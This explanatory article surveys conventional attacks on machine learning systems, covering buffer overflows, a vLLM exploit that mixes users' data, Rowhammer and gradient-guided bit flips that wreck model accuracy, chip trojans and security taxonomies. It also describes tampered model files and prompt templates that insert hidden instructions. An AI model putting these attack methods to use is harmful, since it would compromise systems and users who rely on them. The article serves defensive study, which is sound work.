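# Hardware and Conventional Software Exploits Against Machine Learning Systems

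## What lies beneath a machine learning model, and why attacks there bypass its robustness

A machine learning system consists of a trained model and the programs, drivers, memory and chips that run it. The model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of stored numbers determined by training. Most research on the security of these systems deals with ML-specific attacks, which work through what the model has learned. For example, an attacker can change a few pixels so that an image classifier mislabels a picture (an adversarial example), or plant misleading examples in the training data (data poisoning). Conventional attacks exploit ordinary flaws in the underlying software or hardware, and would work in much the same way if the machine were running unrelated software.

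Researchers have warned about conventional attacks on machine learning systems since at least 2017. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build and run models, and found dozens of flaws. They pointed out that models take little code but frameworks take a great deal. TensorFlow already had more than 887,000 lines, and Caffe used more than 130 outside libraries. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned that neglecting traditional threats makes compromise "trivial lower down the software stack".

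### One request, from the network to the chip and back

Suppose a person uploads a photograph to an online service that names the object in it. The upload first reaches the network interface, the address at which the service accepts connections. Anyone who controls this layer can read unencrypted requests and replies, block them, or answer in the model's place. Much serving software leaves controlling access to the operator. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, gives two examples. Ollama, a program for running language models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the network. Ray, which spreads computing jobs over many machines, has a control panel with no login by design, on the assumption that a firewall protects it.

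The next component is the input decoder, which turns the bytes of an image file into the array of numbers that the model takes. Decoders have to handle files made by strangers, and programmers often write them in languages that do not check where data goes in memory. The classic result is a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a fixed area of memory, the buffer, than it can hold, and the surplus overwrites whatever lies beyond. The *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI lists the possible effects as corrupted data, exposed data, crashes and unauthorised code execution. Xiao and colleagues found a simple case in OpenCV, a widely used image library. One buffer held 1,024 bytes, but the image file specified how much data to copy, so the file's author could choose the amount. They used a malformed image to take control of a machine running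 a sample Caffe classifier. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine over a network. Checking the length before copying prevents this sort of flaw.

The decoded image then goes to the inference server, the program that loads the model, receives requests, runs the model and returns its outputs. Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, describe vLLM, a popular inference server for language models. It schedules requests, prepares inputs, processes outputs and lets many people share one copy of a model, so it also decides which person's data each computation uses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, showed that an attacker can take control of that decision. They used a known remote-code-execution flaw in vLLM to replace the function that looks up each conversation's stored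 working data, so that it always returned the data of the first request. They then sent greetings from two pretend users, Alice and Bob, and both got the reply "Hello, Alice!" The GPU had run only its normal programs, but it had used Alice's data to answer Bob.

The layer below the server is a numerical library such as PyTorch, which breaks the model into multiplications and additions and sends them to the GPU as small programs called kernels. An attacker who can alter this library can read or change every intermediate result. These libraries are hard to inspect, partly because they are written for speed. Ringlein and colleagues put one popular library for a single operation, attention, at more than 70,000 lines of code.

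Ordinary programs use the GPU through its driver. Part of the driver runs with the operating system's highest privileges, and an attacker who controls that part can sometimes control the whole machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes a flaw in the privileged part of Nvidia's driver for Windows and Linux. The flaw could give a user improper access to GPU resources, which might lead to a crash, data tampering or code execution.

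GPU memory holds the model's weights, its input and its intermediate results. An attacker who can read this memory can copy the model or other people's data, and one who can write to it can change what the model computes. Memory errors may also go unnoticed. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* that a stray write on a GPU can cross from one program object into its neighbour without touching any forbidden address. They wrote 149 small test programs, each with one deliberate memory error, and in 134 of them the error had a visible effect when the program ran without protection. Nvidia's checking tool, memcheck, caught 18 of the 144 errors they tried it on. The tests are artificial, so these figures don't measure how common such errors are in real AI software, but they do suggest that a clean memcheck run is weak evidence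 that a program has none.

The last layer is the chip, which does the arithmetic. Whoever controls its design can make it calculate wrongly or leak the data that passes through it. A malicious change to a chip's circuit is called a hardware trojan. The chip usually behaves correctly until some trigger activates the trojan, so the trojan is hard to find by ordinary testing.

The chip passes one score per class back up to the software, which picks the highest. The resulting label stays in ordinary memory until the server sends it. The model has finished computing by then, but every layer above the chip can still corrupt the result.

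### Names and scores for flaws

CVE-2026-24190 is a CVE identifier, the public name of a disclosed flaw. The MITRE Corporation has US government sponsorship to maintain the list of these identifiers, which dates from 1999. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a person who finds a flaw reports it to MITRE or to one of the vendors and research groups authorized to assign identifiers. A vendor that disagrees with an entry can have it tagged as disputed.

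Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), from the catalogue of Croatia's computer emergency team, lists the driver flaw at 7.8. The score is lower because the attacker must already have some access to the machine, but it is still high because the attacker needs few privileges and can do serious damage.

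NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that a CVSS score does not measure risk. NVD assesses only a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is exploiting it. When a vendor publishes no details, NVD staff assume the worst and enter a 10.0. CVE counts do not measure risk directly either. Shi and colleagues list 439 CVEs for TensorFlow and 18 for PyTorch, the larger of the two, but this does not mean TensorFlow is 24 times as dangerous, because the counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws and how diligently each project reports them.

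### What a robustness guarantee covers

Model robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when someone deliberately perturbs its input. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, describe the usual way to study it: the attacker may change the input, but only within a set distance of the original. Formally, a classifier f with weights w is robust at an input x within radius r if

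f(x + d; w) = f(x; w) for every perturbation d with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

The definition requires only that the label stay the same, so it protects a correct answer when f(x; w) was correct to begin with.

For some models, it is possible to prove that no permitted perturbation will change the classification of a given image. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes one method, which uses the margin m between the winning class's score and a rival's, and a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If m > L × r for every rival, where r is the maximum size of a permitted perturbation, no such perturbation can close the gap, and the image is certified.

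But the user of a deployed system never receives f(x; w) itself. What arrives is

y = T(F(x′; w′)),

where x′ is the array that came out of the decoder, w′ the weights actually in memory, F the computation the chip actually performed, and T whatever happened to the label on its way out. Even if the decoder does its job and x′ lies within r of x, the certificate carries over to y only under three further conditions: the weights are the intended ones (w′ = w), the arithmetic is the intended arithmetic (F = f), and nothing touches the output (T leaves every label as it was). Break one of them and the theorem about f remains true. It just no longer describes the system.

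The simplest condition is that the weights stay unchanged. If an attacker changes a stored weight after certification, the machine runs a different function, which the certificate does not cover. A new check would help only if someone had a reason to run it and used the altered copy.

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but chips round them, so even the order of a sum can change its result. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that refuted a verifier's claims of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and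 found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

At standard radii, rounding error looks like a minor threat to robustness certificates unless an attacker has altered the model to exploit it. Murray took three ordinarily trained image classifiers and searched for certified test images that the model would misclassify after a permitted change. The search found none at those radii. Murray then altered the models by adding a huge constant inside each network and subtracting it at the end. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a chip the rounding errors remain. The altered digit classifier was still right on 98.33% of test images, against 98.40% before. It still earned certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%. Murray's paper also supplies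 a certifier that allows for rounding, but its proof assumes that the chip follows standard rules of arithmetic, and a chip with a trojan may not.

### A certified image with the wrong label

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the condition on the output. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives a clear picture of a 3 and gives the class "3" a score of 9.0 and the runner-up, "8", a score of 6.8. The smallest margin is then 2.2. If L is 5 for every rival class and r is 0.3, L × r is 1.5, which is less than 2.2, so the picture is certified. The model outputs 3, and the server stores that answer while it prepares the reply.

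Meanwhile the same program decodes another upload from an attacker. Its decoder has a flaw like one Xiao and colleagues reported in OpenCV's BMP reader, which could write pixel data outside the memory meant for the picture. The stray data overwrites the stored 3 with an 8, so the server sends "8".

Nobody perturbed the first picture, so d = 0, which is within any radius. The weights and arithmetic were also correct. F(x′; w′) = 3, and T(3) = 8. The result would have been the same with a larger r, or even with a model robust to every perturbation. If an engineer runs the picture again the next day, the model returns 3 and its measured robustness is unchanged.

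The example is hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues argued that such a write could replace a classification result, but the attack they completed was the takeover described earlier. To overwrite a particular stored label, an attacker would also have to know or guess its memory address. The patch they reproduce makes OpenCV check an image's declared size before decoding it.

### Three things an attack can harm

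Security engineers classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) calls the pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it. Every CVE entry should involve harm to at least one of these.

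Bob's greeting to "Alice" was a breach of confidentiality, and the overwritten digit was a breach of integrity. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a breach of availability in vLLM, where a valid type of request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of a reply and then stalled their requests altogether. Robustness to perturbation concerns only the integrity of answers to slightly altered inputs.

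Defences tend to be partial too. Shi and colleagues built a system that keeps users' data separate, but they did not try to protect the correctness of answers because they assumed users can spot badly wrong ones. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that starts producing gibberish, but not for the misread digit, since an 8 looks like a plausible answer to anyone who cannot see the picture.

### Where attackers start

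An attacker's options depend first on what they can already reach. A remote user can only send requests, but even well-formed requests can be enough for an attack. Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no special privileges and sends only well-formed requests, and still found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and a similar server, SGLang. The developers have confirmed 10 of them. One bug let a request pick up leftover data from another, so the victim's answer contained a value from a stranger's prompt. A remote user who achieves remote code execution can do more than send requests.

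An attacker who supplies the model file can do more, and without breaking in, because the victim loads the file willingly. The attacker chooses the weights, which is enough to produce the false certificates described above. Some file formats also allow unsafe deserialisation, in which code hidden in the file runs as the program rebuilds the model from it.

Another user of the same GPU, such as another cloud customer, runs programs on the chip that holds the victim's data. In a Rowhammer attack, rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an unprivileged program could use Rowhammer to read and write GPU memory and then gain higher privileges on the main processor.

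A person with physical access may be a thief, a technician or the hosting company's own administrator. Shi and colleagues designed a stricter version of their system to resist such attackers, who may inspect main memory, read GPU memory through hardware channels, or try to recover data left in memory chips after a restart.

A malicious chip supplier acts earliest, while the hardware is being designed or manufactured. A trojan in the circuit would remain even if the buyer inspected all the software, loaded a model they had built themselves and physically secured the machine.

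## How security taxonomies group these attacks with ML-specific ones

A security taxonomy is a structured list of attack types. Security teams use taxonomies to plan defences, sort bug reports and agree on terms. A machine learning taxonomy could omit conventional attacks because other taxonomies already cover them, but a defence plan that omits them will not protect the system.

Microsoft's taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), lists conventional software exploits alongside ML-specific attacks. It has six unintended failures, which need no attacker, and eleven intentional ones. The eleventh is the exploitation of software dependencies, the outside code that a system relies on, through flaws such as buffer overflows. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the taxonomy because more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared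 in two years and practitioners could not keep up. They revised an early version after trying it out on Microsoft's own teams and 23 outside partners.

For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether the attacker violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization", which roughly means bypassing or abusing a permission. This matters to lawyers, part of the intended audience, because anti-hacking laws often depend on unauthorised access. For instance, Siva Kumar and colleagues wondered whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would cover someone who tampers with a model in a public collection.

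They answered "no" for seven failures:

- perturbing an input
- poisoning the training data
- recovering private features from a model (model inversion)
- working out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference)
- copying a model by querying it
- repurposing a model for another task
- placing adversarial examples in the physical world

In these cases the attacker uses the system much as any other user would. For example, the people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, needed only Twitter accounts.

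The four attacks that got a "yes" were a malicious provider recovering a customer's training data, an attacker tampering with models that others download, a company hired to train a model planting a backdoor in it, and an attacker exploiting software dependencies. The access test therefore does not separate conventional attacks from ML-specific ones, since a planted backdoor gets a "yes" even though it works through what the model has learned.

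### Trying the access test on cases

The test is easy to apply to someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a car, but harder to apply to poisoning. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary web request, and changes the data. The taxonomy marks poisoning "no", but this attacker did break into a computer, though not the victim's, so the answer depends on the route as well as the type of attack.

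The "yes" for a malicious provider is also uncertain. Siva Kumar and colleagues add in their detailed table that there may be no access problem, depending on the contract between provider and customer.

With software flaws, the answer is "yes" only if one applies the test to what the attacker can do after the exploit. A person who uploads a malformed photograph to an image classifier has permission to upload photographs, so up to that point the attack looks like an adversarial example. The violation occurs when the photograph causes an overflow that lets the person change memory that no user should be able to change.

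But that reading conflicts with the "no" given to model inversion. One of the vLLM bugs described earlier let a well-formed request pick up a value from another user's prompt, and model inversion also reveals private data in reply to well-formed requests. If the outcome is what counts, both should be "yes". They differ in cause, since the vLLM bug is a programming mistake that developers can correct, whereas model inversion exploits what the model learned. For deciding who should fix a problem, the cause seems more useful than the access test.

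The explanation for the eleventh entry also doesn't fit its example. According to the detailed table, "a trusted party is misusing their access in order to cause harm". In the example, an adversary sends a corrupt input to an image recognition system and exploits a bug in a dependency, the kind of attack that Xiao and colleagues had studied in 2017. That attacker is an ordinary remote user who is trusted only to submit images and who gains access that nobody granted. The explanation would suit a programmer who hides a backdoor in a library they maintain. Very similar wording appears in the entries on malicious providers and tampered models, where it fits better.

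None of the eleven entries mentions hardware. A Rowhammer attack loosely resembles the exploitation of a software dependency, but the weakness is in the memory cells. The supply-chain entry is a loose match for a chip trojan, but it is about downloaded models.

### Where four attacks would go in other lists

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a much larger catalogue. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020. They modelled the matrix on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework. ATLAS groups attacks by tactics (the attacker's aims at each step) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). Most attacks take several steps, so one attack can fall under several tactics.

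In ATLAS, a buffer overflow in an internet-facing inference server would go under Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique taken from ATT&CK. The technique's description does not mention machine learning. A malicious model file falls under at least three entries. Embed Malware covers making the file, Unsafe AI Artifacts covers getting the victim to load it, and AI supply chain compromise covers distributing it. The Embed Malware entry mentions pickle files, a Python storage format open to unsafe deserialisation.

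The closest match for a Rowhammer attack on a model's weights is Poison AI Model, which includes changing weights directly. It covers the effect of the attack but not the bit flips that cause it. A chip trojan belongs under Hardware, a short supply-chain entry that mentions GPUs and other accelerators but comes with little guidance. *Hardware*, the matching page in MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, defines the technique and notes that nobody has yet linked it to any artifacts, meaning the files, devices and other objects an attack touches.

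ATLAS also shows that the two kinds of attack can be hard to separate. Some model files contain a template that the inference server uses to assemble each prompt. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique to ATLAS for altering this template so that the server inserts hidden instructions into every request. The server works as designed, no code escapes, and the weights are unchanged. The same model file could also contain ordinary malware.

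The US standards agency NIST separates the two kinds of attack more strictly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They acknowledge that AI systems also face attacks on the platforms that run them, but leave those, including server overflows, to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". They do include malicious model files, because they count malicious code added by a model's supplier as model poisoning.

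Rowhammer fits only partly within NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues include attackers who control a model's parameters, but they place model poisoning in the training stage, and Rowhammer can change the weights of a model already in use. It does so by exploiting faulty memory, which makes it a platform attack. Chip trojans have no obvious place under supply-chain attacks, because the only entry there in NIST's index is model poisoning.

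The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a shorter list, from a non-profit best known for ranking web security risks. Its 2023 edition has an entry called Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and the 2025 edition keeps the category. SnailSploit, a security site, cites the 2023 entry in a guide that recommends loading models in isolation and avoiding pickle, so a malicious model file fits the category well. An overflow would fit if it were in a third-party component, which most inference servers are for the companies that use them. Rowhammer does not fit naturally anywhere in the list. A chip trojan is a supply-chain attack in the ordinary sense, but readers are unlikely to look for one in a list for application developers.

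Few taxonomies mention malicious accelerators more directly. AATMF, a little-known catalogue of attacks on AI, has an entry for hardware supply-chain attacks that includes backdoors in GPU drivers. Drivers are software, so a backdoor in one is not strictly a chip trojan. But the entry's suggested defences include attestation, monitoring for unusual power use, and tracking hardware from factory to data centre, all of which make sense against altered chips.

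The table compares the five lists. The placements are judgements based on the wording of the entries.

| List | Server buffer overflow | Malicious model file | Rowhammer attack on weights | Chip trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Software dependencies | Supply chain | No clear place | No clear place |
| ATLAS, from MITRE | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Embed Malware, Unsafe AI Artifacts and supply chain | Poison AI Model, for the effect only | Supply chain: Hardware |
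| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Left to conventional taxonomies | Supply chain: Model Poisoning | Partly model poisoning, partly outside the list | No clear place |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Supply chain, if in a third-party component | Supply chain | No clear place | Supply chain, at a stretch |
| AATMF, hardware entry only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Hardware supply chain |

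The malicious model file is the easiest of the four attacks to classify, perhaps because it is the only one in which the model itself carries the attack. Rowhammer is the hardest because it can work on an ordinary memory chip, without supply-chain tampering, and need not involve a software bug.

### One list or two

The main argument for listing conventional and ML-specific attacks together is that attackers do not care which kind of flaw they use. Marshall and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was "still easier to compromise software layers beneath AI/ML" than to attack the learning layer. This is an old expert opinion, offered without measurements. But the argument holds even if conventional attacks are only sometimes easier, because a defender who has planned only for adversarial examples will be unprepared in those cases.

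Attackers can also combine conventional and ML-specific attacks. When it released the Threat Matrix, Microsoft reported that attackers on machine learning systems used phishing and other traditional techniques alongside adversarial ones. Suppose someone breaks into a company's storage and copies the weights of its malware detector. They can then search offline for malware that the detector will miss, and the company will see none of the failed attempts. A team that considers only the conventional break-in or only the ML-specific evasion may badly underestimate the damage.

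The argument for listing the two kinds of attack separately is that their causes and remedies differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared flaws in machine learning with ordinary software flaws to see whether the usual disclosure rules still worked. It found that patches for machine learning flaws often fix the problem only partly, and may be expensive or make the system perform worse. A flaw may also exist in just one customer's version of a model, because many systems adapt to their users. An overflow in an image decoder, by contrast, affects everyone with the same version, and a length check can remove it.

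CSET's summary also lists bugs in machine learning software among the attacks on machine learning. Its points about partial patches and user-specific flaws apply poorly to those bugs, so a reader who applied them to the whole list might wait for a mitigation when an update was available.

Siva Kumar and colleagues found that software developers and lawyers tended to interpret machine learning failures as familiar attacks, such as data theft. Listing conventional and ML-specific attacks under the same headings could also mislead readers by encouraging this habit.

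MITRE ATT&CK is also large. According to its *Updates* (2026), the October edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' computer networks alone. Copying them all into a machine learning taxonomy would make the ML-specific attacks hard to find, and the copy would soon be out of date. ATLAS partly avoids these problems by borrowing selected techniques and linking each one to its original.

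The arguments for joint and separate lists mostly concern different tasks. A joint list is better for deciding what to defend, which requires seeing every route to the system, while separate lists are better for repairing a flaw, which requires knowing its cause. The NIST taxonomy is a reasonable reference on adversarial machine learning, but a company that used it as its only checklist would have no entry for an overflow in its inference server. In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) takes the practical approach of mapping risks to both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS.

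Separate lists are a problem for attacks that involve both conventional security and machine learning. A conventional taxonomy may classify a Rowhammer attack as memory tampering without covering how a changed weight affects a model, while a machine learning taxonomy may cover the changed weight but not the memory tampering. The security and machine learning teams could each reasonably assume that the other had dealt with the attack.

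### How Microsoft joins the two in practice

Microsoft uses a joint list for planning, then sends different flaws to different places. The threat-modelling guide by Marshall and colleagues follows the eleven intentional failures. It is for design reviews, in which engineers work out, before releasing a product, how someone might attack it. Security engineers and data scientists usually have different skills, so the guide gives them common questions. These include what a well-formed input looks like, which outside code and data the product depends on, and how anyone would notice wrong outputs that cause no error.

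For most of the threats, the guide also gives a "traditional parallel" and a severity. It compares targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, in which an outsider gains powers they should not have, and rates it critical. It compares random misclassification to a temporary denial of service and gives it a lower rating, important. These parallels help security engineers judge unfamiliar problems, but they are loose. For example, an attacker who can make a classifier misread one picture has much less control than one who can run programs on the server.

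The brief entry on software dependencies refers readers to their security team and Microsoft's normal rules for secure development. The severity of the issue depends on the type of flaw. This brevity seems right because a machine learning guide has little to add about preventing buffer overflows. The entry is mainly useful for ensuring that someone in the review asks about dependencies.

Once someone finds a flaw, responders use a table called a bug bar to decide how serious it is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote one for machine learning to supplement Microsoft's existing bug bar for traditional flaws. It has nine threats instead of eleven, partly because it omits software dependencies and leaves those flaws to the existing bar. Microsoft's severity classification for Windows, one of the ordinary bars, gives a flaw the more serious rating if it can combine with a feature that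 is working as intended to produce a more serious type of attack.

A later Microsoft severity table for AI systems makes the division clearer. It covers attacks that manipulate a model's response to a request, corrupt the model during training, or infer private information through the model itself. Responders use the existing rules for tampering if an attacker changes the weights after training, and those for information disclosure if someone gets private data through a badly configured storage account.

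If the earlier picture of a 3 comes back as an 8, responders have to find the cause before they can rate the flaw, because the user sees the same 8 whatever the cause. If an attacker perturbed the picture, the 2019 guide would rate the attack as critical. The later table would do so only if the attack let the attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the only result is a wrong answer, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately. If a Rowhammer attack changed a weight, the rules for tampering apply. If a buffer overflow replaced the label in memory, the ordinary bug bar applies.

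### What a list can show about risk

A taxonomy shows which attacks its authors considered and how they thought the attacks were related. Readers can use it to find gaps in a defence plan, such as having no one responsible for GPU memory. But the number of entries doesn't measure how often attacks happen. Only one of Microsoft's eleven intentional failures is about software dependencies, but they could account for more or less than an eleventh of attacks. That entry covers bugs in any library, while adversarial examples are split into two entries, one for digital inputs and one for the physical world.

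A taxonomy's growth is also a poor guide to how common attacks are. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with much of the work on language models and AI agents. The additions reflect what the participants studied and submitted, and could have been made even if attacks had become rarer. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, but that count measures academic interest.

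MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for each technique, based on the level of evidence for its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" is the next level. The highest is "Realized", which means that the technique has been observed in real attacks on AI systems, according to insidejob's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, from a site that reproduces ATLAS entries.

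In the 2026 edition, Exploit Public-Facing Application and Embed Malware are Realized, Poison AI Model is Demonstrated, and Hardware is Feasible. These labels are useful for deciding what to look at first, but they do not measure how often attacks happen. A technique could be Realized after a few incidents or after thousands. A Feasible one might be rare or hard to detect, a particular worry with hardware trojans. Each label also applies to a whole technique. Poison AI Model covers poisoned training data as well as direct changes to weights, so its label does not show that anyone has carried out a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. Estimating the frequency of attacks requires observations of real systems, such as incident reports and records from decoy servers.

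## Simulations: how few flipped bits change what a model does

A computer stores a model's weights in memory as bits, and an attacker who flips the right ones can change the model's answers. Most of the evidence about which flips matter comes from simulations, in which researchers flip chosen bits in a copy of a trained model using software and compare its accuracy on test questions with the original's. These simulations measure how much harm a flip would do, but not whether an attacker could cause it in a real memory chip.

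### Why bits differ in importance

Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. In the half-precision format, one bit holds the sign (s), five hold the exponent (e) and ten hold the mantissa (m), which supplies the digits. For ordinary values, the weight is

v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, m = 0 and e = 14, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. Its five exponent bits are 01110. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead would give about 0.5005, which makes no practical difference.

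The top exponent bit is 0 in any number between −2 and 2, and most weights fall in that range. Flipping the bit to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536.

Quantised models store most weights as small whole numbers, often 8 bits long, to save memory and time. The usual encoding is two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping its top bit, the sign bit, gives −128 + 3 = −125. To get the actual weight, the program multiplies the stored number by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0.03 to −1.25.

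That change is large but limited, because designers typically set the scale so that the largest weight in a layer becomes 127 or −127. A damaged weight is therefore about as large as the largest ones the layer already had.

### From one weight to a wrong answer

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier receives the inputs 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 and multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. The sum is 0.4 − 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.54. If flipping one bit turns the first weight into 32,768, the sum becomes about 26,214.

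The neuron then applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so 26,214 passes to the next layer. If that layer adds 0.1 times this value to the score for "cat" and −0.2 times it to the score for "dog", the cat score rises by about 2,621 and the dog score falls by about 5,243. The other neurons contribute only a few points each, so the model will now answer "cat" for almost any picture that makes the first input clearly positive.

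If the original weight had been −0.5, the flip would have made the sum hugely negative, and ReLU would have set it to zero. The model would have lost one neuron's contribution, which often matters little.

### The first studies, 2019 and 2020

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. In the smallest models, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. This would have taken about 942 days for one large model, so in the large models they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the model's accuracy by more than a tenth.

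In 18 of the models, between 40% and 51% of weights were vulnerable. The other model used an activation function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues compared flip directions in five models, and only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage.

In tests that flipped one bit at a time, quantising a digit classifier to 8 bits reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) instead looked for damaging combinations of flips in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million, cut accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

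Researchers found those bits using gradients. A weight's gradient measures how fast the model's error rises or falls as that weight changes. If the gradient is g and a flip changes the weight by δ, the error changes by roughly g × δ. A flip is therefore promising for an attacker if the error is sensitive to the weight, the flip changes the weight a lot, and the change increases the error. Training uses the same gradients to reduce error, and one calculation gives them for every weight, so nobody has to test 93 million flips one by one. The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and each flip also alters the gradients of the remaining weights, so researchers check the most promising flips by running the damaged model.

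A weight's position in the network can matter too. In VGG16, another image classifier, flipping 20 chosen bits in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, but flipping 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues suggested that later layers amplify early errors, though they doubted that this explains every type of network.

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) then moved from simulation to physical memory in *DeepHammer*. They mapped which cells in a real machine would flip under Rowhammer and searched only among the weight bits that they could place on those cells. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced the accuracy of 12 quantised image and speech classifiers to roughly the level of guessing. The attacker had to know the model's weights and run a program on the same machine. The flips also had to be precise, because extra flips sometimes reduced the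 damage.

### Language models

More recent work has applied these methods to language models, which have far more weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating damage from bit flips, describes an attack called GenBFA that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below chance accuracy on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a task of judging whether text is positive or negative. The attack worked with 8-bit integers and with BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. The changed weight stayed within its layer's normal range, so a check for abnormally large weights would miss it.

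These results describe the best flips that a search could find. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable the searches are. The study used five search methods on 8-bit versions of three models. Each method chose 64 bits in each model, and the researchers flipped each bit alone. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU questions by at least half. The same method found no flip that reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by even a tenth, although another method found three that reduced it by half or more.

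On Llama-2-7B, 61 of that first method's 64 flips each raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.4 to more than 1,000. Only one flip halved accuracy, but that count understates the damage because even a model reduced to guessing would not lose half its accuracy. The undamaged model scored 47.1% on questions with four options, and guessing would score 25%, a drop of 47%.

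Measuring accuracy can also fail to reveal a fault. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips that made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half the questions while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Flips found on the language models also damaged, without a new search, models that combine those language models with image input, even though the weights differed.

Random flips are usually much less harmful, but not always. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, with about three flips in every 10,000 weight bits. The model's predictions collapsed in 26 trials, or 5.2%. With 125 million weights, the model probably had more than 100,000 flips per trial, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can cause only a few. However, when the researchers examined typical collapses, they found individual flips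 that could each cause a collapse alone.

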